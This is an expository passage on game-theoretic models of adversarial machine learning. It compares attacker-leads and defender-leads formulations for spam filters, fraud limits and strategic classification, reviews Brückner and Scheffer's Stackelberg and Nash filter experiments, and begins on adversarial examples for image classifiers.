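Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, let the attacker lead. Their survey builds on a model from Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*. The attacker chooses a way $T$ of transforming its objects, such as adding innocent words to spam. The defender observes $T$ and sets the classifier's parameters to the best reply, $h_T$. The attacker foresees this and picks the transformation with the highest profit after the reply:

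$$T^*\in\arg\max_{T} u_A(T,h_T).$$

Liu and Chawla (2010), in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*, also have the attacker move first.

Brückner and Scheffer object that in such models the attacker reveals how future data will differ from today's before the defender has to commit, which goes against the idea of an adversarial problem. The objection is sound for a provider that trains one spam filter and leaves it in place, but much weaker for one that keeps retraining, because spammers reveal their new templates by sending them.

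The two camps also partly describe different decisions. Kantarcioglu and Xi assume the attacker already knows which learning algorithm the defender uses and which attributes it measures. They treat the choice of algorithm and attributes as a step before the game, and note that it gives the defender an advantage, because a defender who dislikes the equilibrium can change the rules by picking other attributes. So the defender in their model chooses the design before the attacker moves and sets the parameters afterward.

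A classifier that measures one attribute illustrates why the design matters. Legitimate objects average 1 on each attribute and the attacker's objects average more, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker earns at most 1 for an object that gets through, minus a penalty for each unit by which the attacker has changed it. The error rates before the attack follow from these distributions, and the equilibrium rates come from the survey.

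| Attribute | Attacker's average | Penalty per unit of change | Error before the attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third attribute separates the two groups best at the start but worst at equilibrium, because the attacker loses nothing by changing it. The best choice is the second attribute, which has neither the lowest initial error nor the highest penalty.

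In the card-limit example, the bank leads if its limit is fixed and follows if it changes the limit often. With the bank as leader, the best limit was 200 dollars. If the fraudster leads instead, perhaps because the charges come from a script that runs unchanged for a week while the bank can change its limit within minutes, the outcome depends on the size of the charge. Against any charge from 200 to 499 dollars, the bank lowers the limit to 200 and the fraudster gets nothing. Only the 50-dollar limit would stop a charge of 199, and that limit costs the bank 600 in lost business, so the bank accepts the theft and keeps the limit at 500 to avoid inconveniencing its customers.

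| Leader | Limit | Charge | Fraudster's gain | Bank's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 200 | 199 | 199 | 449 |
| Fraudster | 500 | 199 | 199 | 299 |

The fraudster earns the same either way, but the bank saves 150 dollars per card by moving second. A bank that could move second gives up that saving if it holds its limit at 200, the solution to the defender-leads model.

The opposite mistake is to behave like a follower without being fast enough. Suppose the bank can change its limit only once a month and the fraudster learns the new limit within hours. If the bank picks the best limit each month against last month's charges, it keeps switching between 200 and 500, and its cost alternates between 449 and 599, averaging 524. It would do better to keep the limit at 200. A slow bank that assumed Kantarcioglu and Xi's order of moves would therefore be misled, and a fast bank that assumed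 Brückner and Scheffer's would be needlessly strict.

### Speed decides the order

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about this dependence on speed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*. A decision-maker chooses a model $\theta$, and a population of users chooses a collective behaviour $\mu$. The decision-maker's loss is $L(\mu,\theta)$ and the users' loss is $R(\mu,\theta)$. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates $\tau$ times.

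If $\tau$ is large, the faster side has nearly reached its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side incurs nearly all its loss against that response. A slow decision-maker faces the loss $L(\mu_{BR}(\theta),\theta)$, where $\mu_{BR}(\theta)$ is the users' best response to the model. Slow users face $R(\mu,\theta_{BR}(\mu))$, where $\theta_{BR}(\mu)$ is the decision-maker's best response to them. These are the losses a Stackelberg leader minimises, so the slower side acts as the leader.

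Their example is a provider that retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their emails once a week. The clicks that spammers get over the week therefore depend almost entirely on the retrained filters. A spammer should look for the email that does best after the provider has reacted to it, rather than the one that best beats Monday's filter. For the same reason, the fraudster settles on 199 dollars although the current limit would let 499 through.

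Neither side has to know the other's losses or compute an equilibrium. A slow decision-maker can deploy slightly varied models, wait for the users to react to each, and move in the direction that lowered its loss. Zrnic and colleagues prove that this leads to the equilibrium with the decision-maker as leader if the loss $L(\mu_{BR}(\theta),\theta)$ is convex in $\theta$ and the users learn well enough that, over time, they do about as well on average as the best single choice in hindsight. If the decision-maker is the faster side and the users learn from experience, average losses approach those of the equilibrium with the users as leader. The proofs require a large gap between the two speeds, so they don't cover cases where both sides adjust at similar rates.

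### Why both sides may want the defender to follow

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, both sides can prefer the users to move first. A version with one feature shows why. A lender predicts how well applicants will do by multiplying a feature by a weight $\theta$. The correct weight for honest data is 1. All applicants want high predictions and can raise their feature by the same amount $m$, up to 2. The lender's best weight is then $1/(1+m^2)$, because a more inflated feature is less reliable. The applicants' gain is $m/(1+m^2)$, which is largest at $m=1$.

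| Leader | Applicants raise the feature by | Lender's weight | Applicants' gain | Lender's added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the lender leads, applicants face a fixed weight and have no reason to raise the feature by less than 2. The lender expects this and gives the feature little weight. Both sides would be better off if applicants could promise to stop at 1, but no applicant would keep that promise against a fixed weight. A lender that reacts quickly gives applicants a reason to stop at 1, because raising the feature further lowers its weight. If applicants can't raise the feature by more than 1, the result is the same whichever side moves first.

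The example is rather artificial, because a lender could cancel an increase that everyone makes by adding a constant to its formula. But Zrnic and colleagues also prove the result for logistic regression, a standard classification method, in a setting where only the people who should get a negative decision alter their features. There, neither side is ever worse off when the users lead, and sometimes both are better off.

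They checked this in simulations with 100 artificial data points and no real users. Each simulation ran for 50,000 epochs, with 200 updates by the faster side in each epoch. When the limit on changes was 2, both sides did better if users moved first and 10 or 50 per cent of the data were positive cases. The two orders converged to the same losses when 90 per cent were positive or when the limit was 1. The pattern was similar when a penalty on changes replaced the limit, and the difference between the two orders disappeared when the penalty was very high and 90 per cent of cases were positive.

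The defender and the attacker can both want to change the order of moves only if their interests partly overlap. In a zero-sum game, whatever the defender gains from the change, the attacker loses.

It also needs users who act together, which is a bigger problem for attacks. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who all log off at once, wait for the platform's algorithm to raise fares, and log back on. Those drivers do lead, but each of a thousand competing spammers sends only a tiny part of the data that the filter learns from, so holding back costs a spammer money and hardly changes the next filter. The provider may still be the one that reacts, but it would be unwise to count on the restraint that makes the reversal attractive.

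### When each side chooses its own timing

Zrnic and colleagues assume that the users' speed is fixed and that the decision-maker can measure it. If both sides choose their speed, they first play a game over who will lead. If both want to lead, each may slow down to get the role, which Zrnic and colleagues suggest could prevent any interaction.

In FlipIt, a game that Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest published in 2013, the players choose only when to move. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server, and either can take it at any moment. Takeovers are silent, so a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player wants to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while making few moves, because each move lowers its score by a fixed amount.

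Suppose an attacker needs ten days of control to break even on a takeover, and the defender resets the password every $P$ days. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule strikes at a random point in the period and keeps control for $P/2$ days on average. The attack is worthwhile only if $P$ is above 20, so a reset every 19 days makes a rational attacker give up. But an attacker who learns the schedule can strike just after each reset and keep control for all $P$ days, so the defender has to reset at least every ten days to deter the attack. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend moving fast and at unpredictable times. If the next reset is equally likely to come at any moment, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker.

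Neither player in FlipIt is a leader in the usual sense, since neither sees the other's latest move. The game suits a company that can't tell whether someone has stolen its credentials or tampered with its model, but can restore both from a clean copy. It fits spam less well, because the provider sees the spam, and retraining a filter doesn't put the provider back in full control.

### Seeing the leader's move through noise

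Attackers rarely see a defence perfectly. They infer it from a limited number of queries, from other people's reports or from an imperfect copy. One might expect a small error to make a small difference, but Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

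| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If both choose simultaneously, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

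Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is correct 99 per cent of the time. There is no equilibrium in which the leader plays S for certain, because the follower would expect S, treat any signal of C as an error, and play S regardless. The leader could then switch to C, unpunished, and get 6. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one in which both play C, as if the follower saw nothing.

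Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. With the same 99 per cent signal, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. A signal of C is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower can't dismiss it and responds with C about half the time, just enough to keep the leader from playing C more often. The leader averages 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists if the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

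The game has both equilibria, and the mathematics alone doesn't show which one people will play. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers in each version playing five rounds, each against a new opponent. When one signal in a hundred was wrong, the number of leaders who chose S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When one in ten was wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. With perfect signals it was also 14 in the last round, and Huck and Müller suspect that some of those students had become bored with an easy game. This is clear evidence against Bagwell's prediction, though from small groups. Theoretical work on learning is less encouraging for leaders. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several learning processes and finds that most can end with both players at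 C, even as the noise vanishes.

*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader removes the value of commitment, as noise can. A follower who is sure of what it would see won't look if doing so has a cost, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep its commitment. This applies to attackers too, since test queries cost money and may get an account closed. Commitment regains its value if players choose better actions more often but not always, as in quantal response.

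Bagwell's argument also applies to the inspection game. A user who is certain that the provider inspects 51 per cent of requests would dismiss any evidence to the contrary, so the provider could stop inspecting without prompting an attack. Few attackers are that certain. Suppose instead that each user looks at ten earlier requests and attacks if the provider inspected fewer than half of them. If the provider inspects 51 per cent of requests, about 35 per cent of users will see fewer than five inspections by chance and attack. The provider's best inspection rate is then about 72 per cent, with a loss of about 1.54 per request. If users look at 100 requests, the best rate is about 61 per cent and the loss about 1.26. The loss is about 1 with perfect observation and 2 in the simultaneous game. Against users like these, the value of commitment falls gradually as observation becomes noisier.

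Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) also study noise, in zero-sum games where the leader commits to probabilities and the follower then gets a noisy signal of the action drawn. An equilibrium always exists in these games. In the earlier game with two entry points, the provider guards each one half the time and loses 5 on average. If a leak tells the attacker which one is guarded and is right 80 per cent of the time, the average loss rises to 8. With a perfect leak, it rises to 10. A provider that randomises should therefore worry about leaks of individual draws but welcome the attacker's accurate knowledge of its probabilities.

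### What the order means for testing

A test of a defence also has an order of moves. Let $d$ be the defence and $a_0$ an attack recorded before $d$ existed. Running the old attack against the new defence measures $u_D(d,a_0)$, the defender's payoff when it moves last. If attackers can study the defence once it is in use, the defender moves first and gets $u_D(d,r(d))$, where $r(d)$ is the attacker's best response to $d$.

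Any of the bank's three limits would have stopped all of last year's fraud, but none stops a fraudster who knows the limit, so the attack success rate goes from zero to 100 per cent, the largest gap possible. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers* (2017) points out more generally that classical performance measures can't assess how well a classifier withstands attacks. In late 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to each defence broke most of the recent language-model defences they examined, many of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

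An adaptive test restores the order of moves by having the testers design their attack after seeing the defence. A successful attack proves that the defence has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that these testers didn't find any in the time they had. Real attackers may have years and can share what they find. A report of such a test is hard to interpret unless it includes how much the testers knew about the defence and how many attempts they made.

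Testing a frozen system against adaptive attacks is too harsh, however, if the defender reacts in time. Suppose a spam campaign runs for a week at a steady rate and the provider's filter catches up after four hours, so that about 2 per cent of the messages get through. A tester who froze the filter would see all of them get through and might reject a good system. In a fairer test, the testers start the attack, let the provider detect it and retrain, and count the damage in the meantime. But they should choose their attack with the retraining in mind, as the fraudster does by charging 199 dollars. The best choice may well be a quieter attack than the one that best beats today's filter, since the provider may not find the quieter one worth stopping.

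## Solving both versions for a spam filter

A spam filter can have thousands of weights, and a spammer can alter a message in more ways than anyone could list, whereas the bank in the earlier examples had only three limits to choose from. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied prediction games of this size with simultaneous moves. In their 2011 version, the filter moves first. If both versions use the same cost functions, any difference between the two solutions comes from the order of moves.

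### The two cost functions

The filter gives each message a score and blocks it if the score is above zero. A message is a list of numbers $x$, such as a 1 for each word it contains and a 0 for each word it lacks. The score $w^\top x$ is the sum of these numbers after the filter has multiplied each by a weight. The provider's action is the list of weights $w$. It has $n$ training messages $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_i$, which are 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The sender's action is to turn each $x_i$ into an altered message $z_i$. The altered training messages stand in for future mail, which neither side has yet. The costs of the provider and the sender are

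$$C_D(w,z)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{D,i}\,\ell_D\big(w^\top z_i,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

$$C_A(w,z)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{A,i}\,\ell_A\big(w^\top z_i\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i-x_i\|^2.$$

The loss $\ell_D$ is large when a message scores on the wrong side of zero, and $\ell_A$ is large when the score is high. In the logistic version, a message with score $s$ has losses $\ell_D=\log(1+e^{-y_is})$ and $\ell_A=\log(1+e^{s})$. The sender's loss does not depend on the label $y_i$ because the sender represents everyone who sends email, and honest senders also lose when a filter blocks their messages.

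The second term in the sender's cost penalises altering messages, and $\rho_A$ sets the size of the penalty. The second term in the provider's cost is the filter's regulariser, which penalises large weights. Learning methods commonly include such a term because large weights tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. Here, large weights also give the sender more to gain from changing a word.

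The factors $c_{D,i}$ and $c_{A,i}$ let each side give more weight to some messages than others. A provider could, for example, treat a blocked business letter as a hundred times worse than a missed advertisement. In the experiments described below, however, all messages have equal weight.

### When the simultaneous game has one solution

In a Nash equilibrium of this game, the weights and the altered messages are best responses to each other. The game may have several equilibria. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, plots an example in which each side picks a number between 0 and 1. Each side's best responses form a curve, and the three points where the curves cross are equilibria. One of them is worse for both sides than another.

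Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, prove that at least one equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalties are strongly convex, and each side's options form a closed, bounded and convex set. To guarantee that there is only one, they add three conditions:

- The two losses have the same curvature at every score, as the logistic pair does.
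- The product $\rho_D\rho_A$ is large enough. With logistic losses and equal factors, it is enough that $\rho_D\rho_A\ge 1$.
- Either both sides give each message the same factor, or the price of altering one message does not depend on changes to the others.

If $\rho_A$ is 8, the second condition requires $\rho_D$ to be at least 1/8. If the attacker's penalty for altering mail falls to a quarter of its size, $\rho_D$ has to be at least 1/2. This makes sense because, with a smaller penalty, future mail will look less like the training mail, so the filter should fit the training mail less closely.

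The 2009 paper had given conditions for uniqueness, but Christian Kanzow found a mistake in the proof. The proof split a matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow in general. The new conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Brückner and colleagues tested them on samples of 400 emails by running two algorithms from random starting points. When $\rho_D\rho_A$ was a quarter of the value the conditions require, all runs converged to the same equilibrium. When it was an eighth or a sixteenth of that value, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

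A provider that has computed the equilibrium correctly can safely play it only under three assumptions, which Brückner and Scheffer list in their 2011 paper: the sender also plays the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and the sender knows nothing about the chosen filter before writing the mail. The provider can check the second assumption by calculation. The first is harder to believe, because a spammer would need to know the provider's cost function, including the regulariser, to compute the equilibrium. The third fails if the spammer can send test messages.

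### The filter as leader

In the sequential version, the sender sees $w$ and replies with the altered messages that minimise $C_A$. The provider therefore solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{z\in R(w)} C_D(w,z),\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{z}\,C_A(w,z),$$

where the maximum applies the pessimistic rule for ties. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, which means that one optimisation problem sits inside another. It doesn't matter here whether the equilibrium is unique, and only the provider has to know the other side's costs.

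Such problems are hard in general, as the earlier NP-hardness result suggests, and restrictions on what a message can contain make them harder. If a word is either in a message or not, a tiny increase in its weight can make the sender drop it, so the provider can't find better weights by following the slope of its cost function. A common approach replaces the inner problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. Brückner and Scheffer warn that such methods work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum.

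Their Theorem 1 gets around this by giving the sender more freedom. The sender may turn a message into any list of numbers, even one that contains 0.3 of a word. If the sender's loss is also convex and smooth, there is exactly one best reply to each filter:

$$z_i=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{n}{\rho_A}\,c_{A,i}\,\ell_A'\big(w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2\big).$$

With a squared price, as before, the sender changes every feature in proportion to its weight, so the reply to each message comes down to a single number $\tau_i$, however large the vocabulary is. The altered message scores $w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2$, and the two nested problems become one:

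$$\min_{w,\tau}\ \sum_{i=1}^n c_{D,i}\,\ell_D\big(w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

subject to the equation for each $\tau_i$ above. Standard software can solve this problem, although it may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

The problem is simplest when the sender's loss is the score itself. The slope $\ell_A'$ is then 1, and $\tau_i$ is a constant that the provider can compute in advance. If the provider also uses the loss function of a support vector machine, a method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, the game reduces to a known variant of that method with uneven margins. Spam then has to score further above zero than legitimate mail has to score below it, which leaves room for the sender to lower the spam scores.

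The theorem's sender can send fractions of a word, which makes it stronger than a real sender. Brückner and colleagues expect this kind of relaxation to make a filter more defensive than it should be, but less defensive than one built for a worst-case sender, who wants only to increase the filter's errors. The theorem doesn't cover a worst-case sender because that sender's loss isn't convex.

The two versions differ in one term. In the simultaneous game, the provider takes the altered messages as given, so at its best weights

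$$\frac{\partial C_D}{\partial w}=0.$$

A provider that leads also counts how its weights change the sender's reply:

$$\frac{\partial C_D}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial C_D}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz}{dw}=0.$$

### One message and one weight

Suppose there is one spam message with a single feature, $x=1$, to which the filter gives weight $w$. The sender changes the feature to $z$ to minimise $wz+2(z-1)^2$, where $wz$ is the message's score and the second term is a penalty for changing the feature. The provider wants the spam to score 1 and minimises $\tfrac12(1-wz)^2+\tfrac14w^2$. Setting the derivative of the sender's objective to zero gives the reply $z=1-w/4$, so the sender changes the feature more when the weight is larger.

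In the simultaneous game, the provider treats $z$ as fixed, so its best weight is $w=z/(z^2+\tfrac12)$. Solving this equation together with the sender's reply gives $w\approx0.699$ and $z\approx0.825$, and the provider's cost is about 0.212.

If the provider moves first, it substitutes the sender's reply into its own cost before minimising. Since $1-w(1-w/4)=(1-w/2)^2$, this cost becomes $\tfrac12(1-w/2)^4+\tfrac14w^2$, which is lowest at $w\approx0.635$. The sender replies with $z\approx0.841$, and the provider's cost is about 0.209. The sender's cost falls as well, from about 0.638 to 0.585, because the filter gives the feature less weight and the sender has less reason to change it.

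A provider that ignored the sender would choose $w=2/3$. After the sender replied, the provider's cost would be about 0.210, lower than at the Nash equilibrium. Retraining on the altered message would raise the weight to 0.698, and another round of alteration and retraining would raise it to 0.699. Each retraining is the best response to the last message, but the provider ends up slightly worse off, because the extra weight makes the sender alter the message more.

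The provider's loss differs by about 1 per cent between the two orders of moves here because the sender's penalty for alterations is large. The table also gives results for a penalty of $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$, a quarter of the original. All losses shown are the provider's after the sender has replied.

| Provider's approach | Weight, original price | Cost | Weight, quarter price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
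| Ignores the sender | 0.667 | 0.210 | 0.667 | 0.414 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.699 | 0.212 | 0.603 | 0.380 |
| Leads | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.377 | 0.328 |

When alterations are cheap, the Nash filter does better than the one that ignores the sender, and leading lowers the cost by another 14 per cent. Leading can't hurt the provider if the sender sees the weight, because the provider can still choose the Nash weight. At the original price, if the provider uses the leader's weight but the sender can't see it and plays the Nash reply, the provider's cost is 0.214 instead of 0.212. The provider would lose about as much by using the Nash weight against a sender who can see it.

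The example also shows that the uniqueness conditions are stricter than necessary. The sender's loss is linear and the provider's is curved, so their curvatures differ, but there is still only one equilibrium at either price.

### The 2011 experiments

Brückner and Scheffer tested both kinds of filter on four collections of real email. The first came from an email service provider and covered 2007 to 2010. The second combined public mailing-list messages with spam, both from 1999 to 2006. The third was the authors' own mail, and the fourth was TREC 2007, a public test collection that covers about three months. The collections ranged in size from 75,496 to 169,612 emails.

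For each collection, they set aside the oldest 4,000 emails for training. They drew 200 spam and 200 other messages from these, trained every kind of filter on them, and repeated this 20 times. They then tested the filters on the later mail, split chronologically into 20 parts. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that really are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. For each part, they counted a win for one method over another if the difference was statistically significant. With 20 parts in each of four collections, they compared each pair of methods 80 times. The table gives each game-based filter's wins, followed by its losses.

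| Game-based filter | Against ordinary support vector machine | Against logistic regression | Against support vector machine prepared for worst-case changes | Against Nash filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69–6 | 57–5 | 30–18 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54–6 | 48–6 | 23–20 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case sender | 50–8 | 29–0 | 10–39 | 2–57 |
| Nash | 72–0 | 72–0 | 40–6 | – |

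The results clearly favour modelling the sender over ignoring it, but they give almost no evidence about which order of moves is better. The best Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. A fair coin tossed 30 times would give a split at least that uneven about 86 per cent of the time. The Nash filter had the better record against the two ordinary methods, never losing to either. Changing the sender's loss made more difference than changing the order of moves. The filter designed for a worst-case sender did much worse than the Nash filter, perhaps because it was too pessimistic or because its problem was harder to solve.

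Some of these rankings reversed when Brückner compared the methods again, on the same four collections, for a doctoral thesis. Logistic regression beat the ordinary support vector machine 44 to 6 in the 2011 paper but lost to it 40 to 2 in the thesis. In the paper, the worst-case Stackelberg filter lost 39 to 10 to the support vector machine prepared for worst-case changes, but in the thesis it won 36 to 24. The logistic Stackelberg filter still beat the ordinary methods, 63 to 5 and 68 to 5. The 80 comparisons aren't independent, because the same trained filters are tested on all 20 parts of a collection.

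On TREC 2007, most methods did about equally well, and the game-based filters had no significant advantage over logistic regression. Brückner and Scheffer think this is because the collection covers such a short period that the test mail was nearly the same as the training mail. That fits the theory, since preparing for change should help only if the mail changes. But mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, so the gains on the other collections don't prove that spammers were responding as the model assumes.

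Brückner and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2012, in which a simulated sender either left messages unchanged or altered them according to the Nash equilibrium. The table gives the F-measures of ordinary logistic regression and its Nash version.

| Collection | Ordinary, unaltered mail | Nash, unaltered mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Nash, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
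| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the email provider's data, the Nash filter loses 0.033 if nobody alters the mail and gains 0.013 if the sender plays the equilibrium. It would gain on average only if the sender played the equilibrium more than about 70 per cent of the time. On the mailing lists, that threshold is about 14 per cent.

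### Word changes and the price of altering a message

The model penalizes the sender equally for altering spam and legitimate mail, although most honest senders never write with a filter in mind. Brückner and Scheffer therefore checked how many words the sender in the logistic Stackelberg game would change. The table gives the average number per message.

| Price level $\rho_A$ | Spam, words added | Spam, words removed | Legitimate mail, words added | Legitimate mail, words removed |
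|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Legitimate mail hardly changes, because it already gets low scores and the sender has little to gain from lowering them further. This is reassuring about the cost functions, but it doesn't show which row describes real spammers.

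Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_A$ from data. They trained Nash filters on the oldest 2,000 emails of each collection and tested different values of $\rho_A$ on the next 2,000. The value mattered a good deal on later mail but made almost no difference on these test emails, so they couldn't estimate it and fixed it at 8 for the logistic version. This is a serious practical weakness, since $\rho_A$ determines how far the provider should depart from an ordinary filter. In the one-message example, quartering $\rho_A$ lowered the leader's weight from 0.635 to 0.377.

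Brückner's thesis also tries the reverse order, in which the provider sees the new mail before training. This can happen with email that arrives overnight, because the provider doesn't have to sort it until people read it in the morning. The provider doesn't know which of the new messages are spam, but it can give more weight to old training messages that resemble the new ones. This significantly improved the results only on the mailing lists. Brückner suspects it didn't help more elsewhere because new spam campaigns were too different from old ones. If all the old spam advertised watches and the new spam advertises drugs, reweighting the old messages won't help much.

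### Computing cost and faster algorithms

The game-based filters took much longer to train than ordinary ones. One algorithm for the Nash version repeatedly works out both sides' best responses and moves part of the way towards them. It usually needs only a few rounds, but each round involves solving several optimisation problems. Brückner and colleagues found that training this way took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary filter. A second algorithm avoids solving these problems in each round but often needs several thousand steps. The Stackelberg filter with linear loss was the fastest of the game-based filters in the 2011 tests.

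In both papers, the advantage over ordinary filters was greatest with few training messages and shrank as the number grew towards 3,200. In the 2011 tests, the gap in computing time also widened as the number grew. A large provider with millions of labelled messages might therefore gain little, although neither paper tested training sets of that size.

Later researchers found much faster methods for a special case in which both sides have squared losses. The sender wants message $i$ to get a target score $t_i$, and pays $\gamma$ times the squared distance between the original and the altered message. The altered message then scores

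$$\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha t_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma},$$

which is a weighted average of the original score and the target. Suppose a spam message originally scores 0.8, the target is 0 and $\alpha=1$. The altered score is 0.4. If the provider doubles all its weights, the original score rises to 1.6, but $\alpha$ rises to 4 and the altered score falls to 0.32. A provider that took the message as given would expect the score to double.

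*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) turned this special case into single-level problems that have no inner optimisation, and timed them against the 2011 formulation, among others. The faster of these methods still needed an expensive decomposition of a large matrix. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) removed that step with a change of variables that gives the problem the form

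$$\min_{\|r\|=1}\ \|Lr-b\|^2.$$

Here $r$ contains rescaled versions of the weights and of $\alpha$, while $L$ and $b$ come from the data. The provider must now find the best point on the surface of a sphere. That surface isn't convex, but unlike with most non-convex problems, an algorithm can find the global optimum and confirm that it is global. The 2011 method guaranteed only a local optimum. The newer algorithm's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the data, which suits email because each message contains only a small part of the vocabulary.

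*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simplified the calculation further. The algorithm factorises one matrix at the start, then each later step solves an easy linear system and rescales the result to length 1. They report the same accuracy as earlier methods in much less time, especially on data with many features that are mostly zero. But the squared loss is less natural for a spam filter than for predicting a quantity, because it penalises the filter for scoring a spam message far above 1, even though the filter is right to block it.

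Other researchers have instead made the model of the sender more realistic. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the sender has a single best reply. It models the sender as a random source of messages, and the provider prepares for whichever of the sender's equally good options is worst for the provider. The paper reports significantly better performance than the existing approach. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) extends this model and applies it to four public spam collections, the largest with 75,419 emails.

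### Several providers and one sender

Spammers usually write one template and send it to customers of many email providers. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models this as a game in which several defenders choose their weights simultaneously, and one attacker sees all the weights and responds with a single set of altered data. The defenders play a Nash equilibrium among themselves and, as a group, move before the attacker.

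The number of providers matters because the sender alters a message once and benefits at every provider. In the squared-loss example, alteration lowered a spam message's score from 0.8 to 0.4. If four providers use the same weights, $\alpha$ is four times as large and the score falls to 0.16 at each. This has the same effect as cutting the price of alteration to a quarter, so a provider that estimated the price as if it were the sender's only target would prepare for too little alteration.

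Each provider minimises only its own cost, but its weights also affect the other providers because they help determine the message that all of them receive. The exact game is hard to solve, so Tong and colleagues replace each provider's cost with an upper bound. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium in which all providers use the same weights, and it can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem. In their experiments, where the task was to predict quantities rather than sort email, these weights withstood attacks much better than those from ordinary regularised regression.

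## Solving both versions for an image classifier

An image classifier uses the colour values of an image's pixels to score each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. In 2013, papers by Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

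Most research on adversarial examples uses zero-sum payoffs. The minimax theorem alone doesn't show whether the order of moves matters here, because a defender who picks the weights of a neural network has infinitely many options.

### Adversarial training

Experiments usually limit how far the attacker can change an image. A common limit lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one small step many times:

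$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\ell),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big).$$

The attack moves every pixel by $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the network's loss $\ell$, then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the limit $\epsilon$. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) tried it on an ordinary network, which classified 88 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly without the attack and none correctly under it.

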